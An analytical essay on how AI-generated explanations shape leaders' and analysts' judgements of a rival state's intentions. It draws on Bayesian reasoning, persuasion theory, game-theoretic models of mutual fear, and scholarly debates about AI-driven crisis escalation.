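# How AI-generated explanations affect human judgement of an adversary's intentions

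## Judging an adversary's intentions, and what an AI explanation adds

An intention assessment is a judgement about what an adversary plans to do, or how it would respond to a given act. An adversary is an actor, often a rival state, whose interests conflict with the decision-maker's and whose next move matters to the decision. Leaders, diplomats and intelligence analysts have always had to make these assessments from incomplete evidence. They can now also ask a large language model, an AI system that answers in fluent prose and usually gives reasons. Understanding how those reasons affect readers' beliefs, confidence and choices requires psychology and political science as much as computer science.

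Suppose a prime minister learns on a Monday evening that a neighbouring state has moved three armoured brigades to within forty kilometres of the border. The neighbour's government calls it an exercise. Calling up the reserves would take two days, and the neighbour would see it happening and might strike first, but waiting might mean losing the border towns. The cabinet meets at six the next morning. An adviser gives an AI model the satellite reports and diplomatic cables and asks what the neighbour will do. The model puts the chance of a limited attack within the week at 70 percent and gives a page of reasons: the neighbour's president needs a success before an election, the brigades have brought field hospitals, which exercises seldom need, and the president's circle sees past restraint as weakness. The explanation is clear, but nobody in the cabinet can check the claim about the president's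 circle before the meeting.

### Why intentions are harder to judge than capabilities

The prime minister's staff can count the adversary's brigades, but a plan to use them may exist only in the heads of a few people. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (International Security, 2015) that even in open democracies, a handful of officials hold the plans for using force against a major rival, and that they want to keep those plans secret and can lie if pressed.

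Secrecy would be less of an obstacle if one government could simply ask another what it intends. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, considered why German leaders in 1914 did not ask their British and Russian counterparts what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. He answered with a simple bargaining model. State A decides how much of a disputed good to seize, and state B then either accepts the loss or goes to war. A does not know how bad B would find a war. Suppose B can first announce what it would fight for. If A seized less after some announcements than after others, B would always choose the announcement that led to the smallest seizure, whether or not it was willing to fight. A can work this out, so it learns nothing from the announcement, and the risk of war does not change.

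The July crisis fits the model well. On 18 July 1914 the German secretary of state, Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. In Fearon's account, such warnings had little effect on the Germans because they knew Russia had good reason to make them even if it planned to stay out of a war. A government that does plan to fight may also have reason to hide it, either to protect a first strike or to avoid looking like the aggressor.

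A government's signals carry more weight when they involve a sacrifice or risk that a less determined government might not accept, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or staking a leader's standing at home. Political scientists call such acts costly signals, as opposed to cheap talk. The three brigades are a costly signal, so the prime minister can tell that the neighbour cares about the dispute. But a government that wants a concession might send them just as readily as one that wants the border towns.

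An adversary may not even have a settled plan to discover. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, described a state's intention as how it expects to act across a wide range of future contingencies. He added that these expectations are seldom specific or well developed, and that an actor may not know how it will behave when the moment comes. The neighbour's president may be waiting to see whether the reserves turn out before deciding. Plans also change, as Rosato stresses, when new people take office or the same people reconsider.

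The available evidence usually supports more than one reading. Jervis compared the problem to looking at a ball with one eye: a nearby golf ball and a more distant basketball can cast the same image on the retina, and without other clues the observer cannot tell which it is. Noise and deception surround the clues to another state's intentions, and a view that turns out to be wrong may have had as much evidence behind it at the time as the one that turns out to be right. Jervis argues that Churchill fitted each Nazi action into a theory he already held, much as Chamberlain did. Churchill was right about Hitler, but that did not make his way of handling evidence better. Similarly, a model's correct forecast does not show that it handled the evidence well.

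Often nobody learns what an adversary intended. If the prime minister mobilises and no attack comes, either the mobilisation deterred it or the neighbour never meant to attack, and the outcome looks the same. Rosato notes that even with the documents and hindsight, scholars still argue over whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or hegemony. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, examined more than 30,000 archival documents to learn which signs leaders and intelligence services look at when they judge an adversary. She expressly left aside whether they judged correctly, since that would have required first establishing what the leaders of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union believed their own intentions to be.

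Scholars dispute how far this pessimism should go. Rosato holds that great powers cannot reach confident conclusions about each other's intentions. Many scholars think they can learn something about intentions indirectly, from a state's political system or its conduct, and Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*, disputed Rosato's argument in the same journal. Even if Rosato's claim is too strong, there is reason for caution about AI explanations, because the evidence is thin, the adversary has shaped some of it, and the decision is due before anyone can settle the question.

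### Evidence, prediction and explanation

The page on the adviser's screen mixes three kinds of content. Some of it may be evidence, meaning facts the reader did not have, such as the field hospitals if the staff had overlooked them. The 70 percent figure is a prediction. The rest is explanation in the narrow sense, the reasons that connect the facts to the figure.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, make the separation exact. In their set-up a model takes in features of a case, X, and produces a prediction, Ŷ. The explanation, Z, is a function of those two and of nothing else. They then imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how all these quantities go together with the true state of the world and who always picks the best action on that knowledge. Writing R for the payoff this reasoner can expect from a given body of information, they prove that

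R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

Adding the explanation doesn't change the reasoner's judgement, because the reasoner could have worked out everything in it from the information already available. If an adviser has already read the cables and seen the 70 percent, but the explanation still sways them, either it is helping them overcome some limitation of their own or they are responding to something other than information.

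These limitations are common, and Guo and colleagues describe how an explanation can ease them. A tired reader of two hundred cables takes in their contents imprecisely, and a sentence that points to the field hospitals makes that evidence clearer. Another reader may have the right beliefs but choose badly under pressure, and can use the reasons to judge whether to trust this particular prediction. But someone who knows nothing about how the cues relate to the outcome has no basis for judging either the prediction or the reasons. The explanation may therefore help the ministry's specialist on the neighbouring country, but it cannot help the prime minister.

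A language model also fits the set-up only loosely. It draws on its training data as well as the cables, so a reason it gives ("the president's circle takes past restraint for weakness") may contain a real fact that its readers didn't know, or an invented one, and the two look alike on the page. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) directive that governs American intelligence analysis, requires analysts to avoid this kind of mixing by clearly separating underlying information from assumptions and judgements. They must also say what follows if an assumption proves wrong.

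### What "unverified" means here

An explanation is unverified here when its reader cannot check the reasons before having to act. The term describes the reader's position rather than the quality of the text, so an unverified explanation may be true, and the reader may be able to check it later.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps with a decision to the extent that it lets a person check the AI's answer, and they treat this verifiability as a spectrum. They give the example of a maze. A person asks whether there is a way through, and the AI says yes and draws the path. Finding a path is slow, but following the drawn one takes seconds, and if it reaches the exit, the answer is proved.

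Explanations of an adversary's intentions are among the harder ones to check. The prime minister's staff can look up the date of the election, but they cannot check the step from the election to the attack as they could trace a path through a maze. Finding that a reason is false does not settle whether the neighbour will attack, since it may be about to attack for some other reason. And if the outcome depends on a choice that someone has yet to make, some uncertainty would remain however much the staff checked.

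### Where the reasons come from

An AI explanation is any model-generated text that contains reasons for the model's answer, prediction or recommendation. How the model produced the text matters.

A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. Many current models produce long traces, but users rarely see them. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, no setting returns the raw trace. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but the newest models show nothing by default. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and provides a summary on request. However, people who run OpenAI's open models, whose weights are public, on their own machines can see the raw trace, as the company's guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

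A post-hoc explanation is one the model writes after producing an answer, to justify it. If the adviser reads "70 percent" and types "why?", the model's reply is post-hoc. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Post-hoc explanations raise the most obvious doubts about faithfulness, but a reasoning trace, or someone else's summary of one, can also be unfaithful.

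The explanation on the adviser's screen gives reasons why the neighbour's president will act, and presents them as the basis of the model's prediction. It could report that basis exactly, and so be faithful, but still be wrong about the president. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the reader can check the answer. In their view, even a rationalisation is useful if it allows checking, and a faithful explanation that doesn't allow it is no help. When the question is what an adversary intends, the reader often can't check the answer or be sure that the explanation is faithful.

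A two-sided explanation gives the case for the model's answer and the case against it. For the prime minister, the case against might include the facts that the brigades have brought no bridging equipment and that the neighbour announced the exercise in the spring. The term describes an explanation's content rather than its timing, so a post-hoc explanation can be two-sided. ODNI already requires something similar of human analysts, who must identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses.

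### Probability, confidence and reliance

The 70 percent is the probability of an event, whereas confidence is how sure a person is of a judgement. Two analysts may both put the chance of attack at 70 percent, but if one relies on an intercepted order and the other on a general sense of how such presidents behave, the first has reason to be far more confident. ODNI assigns words to bands of probability ("likely" covers 55 to 80 percent) and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because, according to a research note from National Intelligence University, mixing them had confused senior readers. An explanation can change either one. It might raise the prime minister's estimate from 70 to 85 percent, or it might leave the estimate at 70 and make her more confident in it, which would show only later, in how she treats the next report.

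Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence or probability and how often they are right. It is hard to assess from one case. Friedman (2025) writes in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that if a general gives a battle a 70 percent chance of success and loses, it is hard to know whether the general judged poorly or was unlucky. Assessing calibration requires collecting many forecasts made at 70 percent and checking whether about 70 percent of them came true. This is difficult in national security because the important events are rare, officials seldom put numbers on their judgements, and the most important judgements are often classified.

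Reliance means following the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong, and military and human-factors researchers usually call this automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, the rejection of automated advice that is right, or a preference for a human adviser who is no better. Suppose that the model's answer amounts to "they will attack":

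| | The prime minister follows the advice | The prime minister does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | Useful reliance: the reserves are in place when the attack comes | Under-reliance, including algorithm aversion: the attack finds the border thinly held |
| **The AI is wrong** | Overreliance, or automation bias: a needless mobilisation, which may provoke a war | Sound rejection: the exercise ends and the brigades go home |

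A good explanation would lead people to follow the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. An explanation that is merely persuasive leads people to follow the advice more often in both cases. Whether that helps depends on how often the AI is right, and on how serious it is to follow wrong advice compared with rejecting right advice.

Fok and Weld point out a defect in the table, which is that it grades a decision by an outcome nobody knew at the time. They imagine two identical loan applications on which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so the table counts following the advice as right in the first case and wrong in the second. They would rather call reliance appropriate when the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better than the person would alone. That standard is fairer, but applying it requires a record of how the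 AI has done on similar questions, and for surprise attacks that record is short. The prime minister's case is even worse, because once she has mobilised and no attack has come, nobody can tell which row of the table she was in.

### Why most of the evidence is indirect

A direct test would show an AI explanation to some officials in a real crisis, withhold it from others, and later compare their judgements with the adversary's actual plans. Governments are unlikely to allow such an experiment, and the plans are usually unavailable, so researchers have studied parts of the problem instead. Theorists calculate how much a plausible story should change a belief. Psychologists ask people to explain events and measure how this affects their confidence, with no AI involved. Computer scientists test AI explanations on questions with known answers, which generally means questions where no opponent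 is trying to mislead anyone. Forecasting studies come closer because they concern real events whose outcomes eventually become known, but the forecasters don't face the stakes of a war. Soldiers and cadets have taken part in experiments on identifying and striking targets, where the uncertainty is mostly about what an object is and much less about what someone intends to do. In crisis exercises, players do have to judge the adversary's next move, but they know it is an exercise. Simulations that contain only models can show what kind of account a leader might receive, but not how the leader would interpret it. Reports from military and intelligence use involve real stakes, but much of the detail is secret and there is no comparison group that went without the AI.

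## Theory: how far a plausible explanation should change a belief and a choice

Probability theory gives a standard for how far the prime minister's belief should move when her adviser shows her an AI-generated explanation of the neighbour's plans. Game theory shows what happens when two governments each change their beliefs too much. Both apply directly to judgements of intentions, but they use invented figures, so they can show what a given mistake would lead to but not how often officials make it.

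### An account as evidence

Leave the model's 70 percent aside for a moment and consider only the fact that it has written an account in which the neighbour attacks. Suppose that the prime minister, having read the cables, puts the chance of an attack at 0.20. Suppose also that the model writes a "they will attack" account in 90 percent of the cases where an attack really is coming, and in 60 percent of the cases where it isn't. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here it is 90/60, or 1.5. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

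odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A probability of 0.20 is odds of 0.25 (one to four). Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.375, which is a probability of about 0.27.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such crises, 200 end in an attack, and the model writes the alarming account in 180 of them. The other 800 are harmless, and it writes the account in 480 of those. So 180 of the 660 alarming accounts, or 27 percent, come before an attack.

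The prime minister can easily forget the 480 harmless cases because she sees only one account, and it fits a hostile neighbour very well. She might suppose that the model would write such an account in only 15 percent of harmless cases. She would then treat the account as six times likelier under hostility, and her belief that the neighbour is hostile would rise to 0.60. Her mistake is to underestimate how often the same model writes this kind of account about a neighbour on exercise.

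The model's reassuring answers deserve more weight than its alarming ones. It actually writes "they will hold back" in 10 percent of hostile cases and 40 percent of harmless ones, a ratio of 0.25, so that answer should lower a reader's probability of an attack from 0.20 to about 0.06. If she knows the true rates, her beliefs will still average 0.20 over many crises. If she assumes that the model gives alarming answers in only 15 percent of harmless cases, when the true figure is 60 percent, they will average about 0.41, twice the real frequency of attacks.

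If the model writes an equally good case for an attack whether or not one is coming, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief should stay at 0.20, however good the writing. An adviser can cause this by asking the model to "explain why they are going to attack", because a compliant model will produce an explanation in nearly every case, whether the adversary is hostile or harmless.

The staff may be able to check a new fact in the account, such as the field hospitals, and that fact has its own likelihood ratio. But the prime minister shouldn't count the cables twice. Her 0.20 already reflects them, so the 90 and 60 percent must be rates among crises with similar cables. If the model has only rearranged what she has already read and understood, its account has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for her, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' result that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner.

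Suppose the adviser asks the model again and gets the same answer. Two independent sources, each with a ratio of 1.5, would justify a belief of 0.36, and five would justify 0.65. But a second answer from the same model, based on the same cables, is not independent of the first. Its weight depends on how likely the model is to produce it after producing the first, in hostile cases compared with harmless ones. If the model nearly always repeats itself, that probability is close to 1 in both, and the belief should stay at 0.27. Another company's model adds independent evidence only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's, and models trained on much the same text may share many mistakes.

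In a real crisis nobody knows the two rates, so the prime minister has to guess them to decide how far to change her belief. If the rate in harmless cases could be anything from 30 to 90 percent, her belief should be anywhere from 0.43 (at 30 percent) to 0.20 (at 90 percent).

### Why a fitting story persuades

Economists have a theory of why readers guess too high. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study persuasion that adds no facts. The persuader offers only an interpretation, meaning a rule for how likely the known facts would be under each possible state of the world. The reader adopts whichever interpretation on offer makes the known facts most probable.

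In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. If one unknown success rate applies to all five, an investor who starts with no view about that rate should give the sixth company a 57 percent chance of success. The entrepreneur claims that everything changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the chance to 80 percent. The single-rate explanation is the true one, but the results have a probability of only 1.7 percent under it, compared with 8.3 percent under the entrepreneur's explanation. An investor who judges explanations by how well they fit the results will therefore prefer the false one, which fits five times as well.

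Suppose a neighbour backed down in two border disputes and used force in the next three, and an AI explains that a new circle took over around the president after the second. The explanation fits so well partly because the model had the whole record when it chose where to put the break, which could have come at any of four points. If a careful reader starts with a 50 percent probability of no change and divides the rest equally among the four possible breaks, she ends with a 70 percent chance of force next time and a 38 percent probability that the AI's explanation is right. The explanation should shift her beliefs somewhat, but by much less than its fit suggests.

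There is a limit to what a story can do, and it follows from Bayes's rule:

belief after = belief before × (probability of the facts if an attack is coming) ÷ (probability of the facts overall)

The middle term cannot exceed 1, so the new belief cannot exceed the old one divided by the story's overall fit. The reader also won't adopt a story that fits worse than her own. Suppose the troop movements have a probability of 0.40 under the prime minister's own reading. No competing story can then raise her belief from 0.20 to more than 0.50. If the probability under her own reading is only 0.20, a story can raise her belief to certainty. There is therefore much more room for persuasion when the adversary's behaviour is baffling, as it tends to be in crises, than when it looks like an ordinary exercise.

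The theory assumes that readers can judge interpretations but don't produce their own. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) gives a computational reason for this: it is hard to find an interpretation that frames known facts to suit a purpose, but easy to check one somebody else found. A language model can now find such an interpretation in seconds.

*Causal Persuasion* (2026), however, cites experiments by Ambuehl and Thysen in which people were remarkably good at discarding interpretations that the data contradicted. That skill would protect the prime minister from an account that gets the position of the brigades wrong, but it wouldn't help her choose between several accounts that all fit the data. The paper also considers a more sophisticated reader, who accepts a causal story only when the data rule out every alternative. Such a reader would never accept any account of the neighbour's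 intentions.

Aina's *Tailored Stories* examines interpretations that are supplied before the facts arrive. Suppose the model offers two of them ahead of tomorrow's satellite pictures. In the first, a neighbour that plans to attack always pulls its brigades back first, as a feint, and a harmless neighbour pulls them back 40 percent of the time. In the second, a neighbour that plans to attack always keeps them in place, and a harmless one does so 40 percent of the time. A prime minister who has no interpretation of her own, and adopts whichever one fits the pictures better, raises her probability of an attack from 0.20 to 0.38 whether the brigades withdraw or stay. A single consistent interpretation couldn't raise it in both cases, because if a withdrawal is evidence for an attack, staying put has to be evidence against one.

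Asking a second model to argue the other side is an imperfect remedy. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition between persuaders favours stories that fit the known facts too closely. A story that makes the facts look unsurprising gives readers no reason to revise their beliefs, so competition tends to leave them near where they started, even when the facts should change their minds. They also find that a persuader does better by tailoring a private message to each reader, so ministers who consult a model separately may each receive an account built on their own assumptions.

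A slanted account can still help a minister whose own reading of the neighbour is bad enough. Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion into what the reader would gain by replacing her own reading with the true one and what she then loses by replacing the true one with the persuader's. She benefits overall when the gain is larger than the loss.

### Confidence and the search for more information

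An explanation can also change a decision without changing the probability behind it. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) separates three things that people mean by confidence: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much the judgement would respond to new information. In an experiment with national security professionals, each of the three had a distinct effect on how participants evaluated high-stakes decisions. The work did not concern AI explanations, but an explanation could end a search too early through the third kind of confidence, by making people think that new information would barely change their judgement.

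Suppose the prime minister puts the probability of an attack at 0.60, and that a needless mobilisation and an unprepared border would be equally bad, a loss of 10 each. She should then mobilise whenever an attack is more likely than not. If she mobilises now, her expected loss is 4, because there is a 40 percent chance that no attack is coming. But an agent in the neighbour's defence ministry will report at midnight, and the agent is right four times in five. An alarming report would raise her probability to 0.86, and a reassuring one would lower it to 0.27 and make her stand down. If she acts on the report, she will be wrong one time in five, for an expected loss of 2. The report is therefore worth waiting for if the delay itself adds an expected loss of less than 2.

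Now suppose the AI explanation adds that the neighbour will hide its preparations even from its own ministry. The prime minister still puts the probability of an attack at 0.60, but she now thinks a reassuring report would be 0.8 times as likely before an attack as before a quiet week. Such a report would lower her estimate only to 0.55, and she would still mobilise. Since neither possible report could change her decision, she gives the order at once instead of waiting. If she is wrong about the agent, she has doubled her expected loss, even though her estimate of the danger has not changed.

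Confidence isn't always a mistake, since acting at once is right when the loss from delay would exceed 2. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* notes that some scholars argue national security officials have too little confidence, because their professional cultures may discourage analytic risks. But in that article Friedman analyzed more than 60,000 assessments by officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found overwhelming overconfidence and a particular tendency to give high probabilities to things that weren't true. If explaining an event makes people more confident in it, as psychology experiments without AI suggest, an AI explanation would make many of these officials even more overconfident.

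### When both sides are afraid

So far the neighbour's plans have been fixed, and the only question was whether the prime minister would judge them correctly. Often the neighbour is trying to judge her plans too. Give each government a choice between attacking and holding back, with these payoffs:

| | The rival holds back | The rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Attack** | 2 | 1 |

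Both governments like peace best. Each would rather fight than have the other catch it unprepared. If p is the probability that the rival attacks, then

holding back is worth 3(1 − p),

attacking is worth 2(1 − p) + 1p = 2 − p.

Attacking is better than holding back when 2 − p is more than 3 − 3p, which means when p, the probability of a hostile act, is more than 0.5. The probability above which attacking becomes better, here 0.5, is the decision threshold.

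The prime minister holds back when her belief is 0.20, and she still does at 0.27, the correct belief after an alarming account. If she overrates the account, her belief rises to 0.60. Holding back is then worth 1.2 and attacking 1.4, so she attacks. If the neighbour's president has a similar model and makes the same mistake, both attack, and each gets 1 instead of 3.

If two peaceful governments each have a model that writes an alarming account in 60 percent of harmless cases, and the models err independently, at least one government receives such an account 84 percent of the time. If the models always err together, the figure is 60 percent. Governments that read these accounts correctly would not start a war because of any of them.

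When the stakes are lopsided, the prime minister can read an account correctly and still go to war because of it. She attacks if the probability that her rival will attack exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the loss from attacking a rival who would have held back (3 − 2), divided by the sum of that loss and the benefit of not being caught unprepared (1 − 0). If a surprise attack would be a catastrophe, worth −2 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 0.25, so she holds back at a probability of 0.20 but attacks at 0.27.

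She can also pass her threshold without using an AI model herself. Suppose she knows that the president uses one and overrates its accounts. There is a 0.20 probability that he is hostile and will attack. If he is peaceful, there is a 0.60 probability that his model has alarmed him into attacking. The probability of an attack is therefore 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68, well over her threshold. Her fear is accurate, and 0.48 of the 0.68 comes from the chance that he is peaceful but attacks out of fear.

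Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this sort of compounding could trap two rational players who both understood the situation. Small initial chances of a surprise attack would grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side took account of the other's fears. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, model this simply. Each leader has a private cost of attacking. Attacking a rival who holds back brings a gain of, say, 1, and holding back while the rival attacks brings a loss of 3. A leader whose cost is 2 has the payoffs in the table, once 3 is added to every entry. Leaders with costs below 1 attack whatever they expect the rival to do, those with costs above 3 never attack, and those in between want to match the rival's choice.

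Suppose the costs are spread evenly from 0 to 5, so that 20 percent of leaders are true aggressors. A leader with a cost of 1.3 would leave a peaceful rival alone. But one rival in five is an aggressor, and at that risk every leader with a cost below 1.4 does better to attack. Now 28 percent of leaders attack, which raises the cutoff to 1.56 and frightens a few more into attacking. The process settles at a cutoff of about 1.67, where a third of leaders attack although only a fifth are aggressors. It stops there because some leaders are so peaceful that they would never attack. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) prove in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that without such leaders it may not stop. For example, with a first-strike gain of 0.1 and costs spread evenly from 0 to 2.9, about 3 percent of leaders are aggressors, but everyone attacks.

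Their 2011 paper adds an outsider who everyone knows wants a war. The outsider only makes a public statement, hawkish or dovish. With the figures above, a hawkish statement raises the chance that the neighbour attacks from 33 to 60 percent, and a leader on the outsider's own side with a cost of 2, who would otherwise have held back, also attacks. Neither leader can safely ignore the statement, because each expects the other to respond to it.

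An AI account shown privately to one cabinet is a poor match for that outsider, who knows how tough one of the leaders really is and chooses when to speak. An assessment that a government publishes, or that each side knows the other has seen, is a closer match, and it could frighten both sides even if neither believed it.

Whether talking helps depends on where the fear comes from. In Fearon's model, a government learns nothing from its rival's announcements, but only one side has something to announce. Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model lets both sides talk and then act, and when aggressors are rare enough, talk can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost nothing. Moderately tough leaders care most about knowing what the other side will do, so they are willing to sound hawkish to get that certainty. Aggressors sound dovish to catch the other side off guard, and the most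 peaceful leaders sound dovish too. When both sides sound hawkish, each learns that the other is not an aggressor, and neither arms. An AI explanation that took a rival's hawkish words as proof of aggression would be wrong in this model, because those words show that the rival is not an aggressor.

Baliga and Sjöström describe Schelling's model as a problem of false alarms, which they say talk cannot solve. They add that their results on talk don't carry over to the outbreak of war when striking first brings a large advantage. An alarming AI account that a leader overrates is a kind of false alarm. Two leaders could completely convince each other of their good intentions over the telephone, and each could still worry that the other's model will later produce an alarming account.

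A government that expects an attack does better to back down if the worst outcome is a war that both sides start, as in the game of chicken. Baliga and Sjöström point out that uncertainty can keep the peace in this case. Giving too much weight to an explanation that predicts an attack would then lead to an unnecessary concession instead of an unnecessary war.

Even an accurate explanation can do harm if uncertainty was deterring both greedy and frightened leaders from attacking. In another of Baliga and Sjöström's examples, a large country is unsure whether a smaller one has weapons of mass destruction. A greedy leader would attack if the smaller country were probably unarmed, and a frightened leader would attack if it were probably armed. Suppose the greedy leader attacks only if the probability that it is armed is below 40 percent, and the frightened leader only if it is at least 60 percent.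 At 50 percent, neither attacks. A convincing explanation that lowers the probability to 20 percent gives the greedy leader a reason to attack, and one that raises it to 80 percent gives the frightened leader a reason to attack, whether or not the explanation is right.

### Johnson's case that simulated futures make crises worse

Johnson (2026), in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, distinguishes forecasting, which estimates how likely an event is, from foresight, which imagines possible events so that people can prepare for them. Generative AI produces vivid scenarios with probabilities attached, and Johnson thinks leaders in a nuclear crisis will mistake these imagined scenarios for forecasts. He calls the result "synthetic foresight" and describes three ways it could destabilise a crisis.

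In the first, extreme escalation becomes thinkable. A model keeps producing scenarios in which a crisis ends in nuclear use, planners who see them repeatedly come to regard them as plausible, and the scenarios enter plans and doctrine. Each of these steps is an empirical claim. Johnson expects models to overproduce escalation because writing about war dwells on it, while crises that died down are less well documented. Simulated crises between models, such as those in King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, can test whether models overproduce escalation. Whether repetition changes planners' minds is a separate question about people. Johnson illustrates this with a model that frequently predicts a Chinese nuclear response to American naval movements, but offers no measurements.

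If planners do respond in that way, they are mistakenly counting one source many times. A hundred runs of one model show what that model tends to write; they aren't a hundred signs of what China would do. Some who use these simulations are careful about this. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from RUSI, a London defence institute, describes running hundreds of structured simulations to explore how escalation develops, and disclaims any attempt to predict. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the American military to use language models to understand escalation pathways, though he opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions.

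It is also unclear whether making catastrophe more thinkable would be bad. Johnson cites Roberta Wohlstetter's finding that American analysts before Pearl Harbor were reluctant to make bold assertions. If analysts tend to neglect unlikely disasters, a model that keeps raising them would correct an error. The harm comes when people go from "we should prepare for this" to "this will probably happen" or "this would be acceptable", and Johnson's argument needs evidence that they do.

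The second danger, misattributed intent, is the closest to the prime minister's situation. For it to arise, several things have to be true:

- The adversary does something that fits more than one intention.
- The AI system reads it as hostile more often than competent analysts would.
- The output, with its percentage or its label, conceals how ambiguous the act was.
- Leaders who are short of time follow the output over the analysts who disagree.

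Johnson's claim about AI systems reading ambiguous acts as hostile is empirical, but he supports it with a conjecture. When Iran retaliated against an American base in Qatar in 2025, it took care to avoid casualties, and human analysts recognised the restraint. He suggests that an AI system might simply have classed the strike as aggression. Anyone could check this by giving several current models the facts of this strike and of other ambiguous acts from history. The results should be compared with human analysts' judgements, since people misread intentions too. Experiments are also needed to test how a display affects its readers and whether leaders defer to it. Johnson draws here on the literature on automation bias, but he also mentions a 2024 exercise on a Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed down to examine the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations, contrary to what his argument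 would predict.

One of Johnson's two fictional scenarios illustrates the error. In 2029, an Indian system estimates a 74 percent chance that Pakistan is preparing nuclear signalling, based on night-time fuel convoys and closed roads near missile brigades. An analyst objects that the convoys match Pakistan's annual exercise, meaning that the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The minister overrules her without answering the point. Johnson wrote the scenarios with the help of language models to show how such systems construct a crisis. The scenarios make his mechanism easier to understand but are not evidence that it occurs.

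The last danger is that simulations feed back into behaviour. In the other scenario, set in 2028, an American system gives an 82 percent chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. The Americans raise their alert level and disperse their aircraft. A Chinese system classifies this as preparation for an American strike and puts the probability at 91 percent, so China mobilises its missile brigades. The American system treats the mobilisation as confirmation and raises its estimate to 95 percent.

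To justify that last step, the mobilisation would have to be about four times more likely if China had planned a strike all along than if it hadn't. But China would probably have mobilised in either case, because the Americans had just raised their alert. The 95 percent is therefore a mistake as a judgement of China's original plans, though it could be about right as a forecast of what a frightened China may do next. If an explanation doesn't separate the two, its reader can't see that her own side's move caused the danger, or that reversing the move might reduce it.

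This feedback is logically sound because it is the mutual-fear game played over several rounds. We still need evidence on whether both sides will use such systems, whether each can see the other's precautions, and whether the systems allow for the effects of their own side's actions. Designers could change the last of these. Johnson doesn't claim that any of the three dangers is inevitable, and he accepts that AI could support restraint under the right institutional conditions.

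### Holmes and Wheeler's case for perspective-taking

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler expect AI to help with the problem that Johnson thinks it will aggravate. In a policy brief collected by Erskine in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, they argue that leaders in a crisis need "security dilemma sensibility", which means being open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear, and recognising that their own actions may have contributed to it. Frightened leaders find this hard. A model does not feel fear, and it can search more history and current reporting than any staff. It might detect patterns that suggest an anxious adversary and help a leader "decipher multiple motives", in the words of Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*

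In the mutual-fear game, learning that the neighbour is frightened changes what the prime minister can usefully do, although it does not by itself make an attack less likely, because frightened governments attack too. An aggressor will attack whatever she does, but a frightened president will hold back if she can bring his estimate of the probability that she will attack below 0.5, perhaps by pulling her forces back from the border or by telephoning him. An explanation that led her to try this could prevent a war that a correct probability alone would not prevent.

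If she has mistaken an aggressor for a frightened rival, though, pulling back invites the attack. Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 paper describes the 1935 naval agreement in which Britain limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of its own. Britain thought trusting Hitler was a chance worth taking, but he had no intention of respecting his treaties. The paper also describes the 1963 test ban treaty, which may have been sincere on both sides. A model could have written a sympathetic account of the other side's fears in either year. If it is as likely to write "they are only afraid" about aggressors as about anyone else, that account too has a likelihood ratio of 1.

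The explanation may still be useful if nobody in the room had thought of fear as a possibility. The prime minister can't test a hypothesis she hasn't considered. If readers seldom produce interpretations for themselves, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume, a model helps her by supplying one she has missed, even when it gives her no reason to believe that interpretation. This is the strongest part of Holmes and Wheeler's case. But the benefit depends on how people use the model, because a leader who asks for the most likely reading may then consider fewer possibilities than before.

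Holmes and Wheeler rest their case partly on thought experiments about the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet leaders. *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, published by the Washington research institute Brookings, uses the same two episodes to argue the opposite. It says an AI system trained on the doctrine of the time might have chosen to launch, whereas the humans involved showed better sense. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Brookings considers an AI that makes the launch decision, while Holmes and Wheeler consider one that advises the person who makes it. But neither episode involved an AI model, so we can't tell from them what one would have advised.

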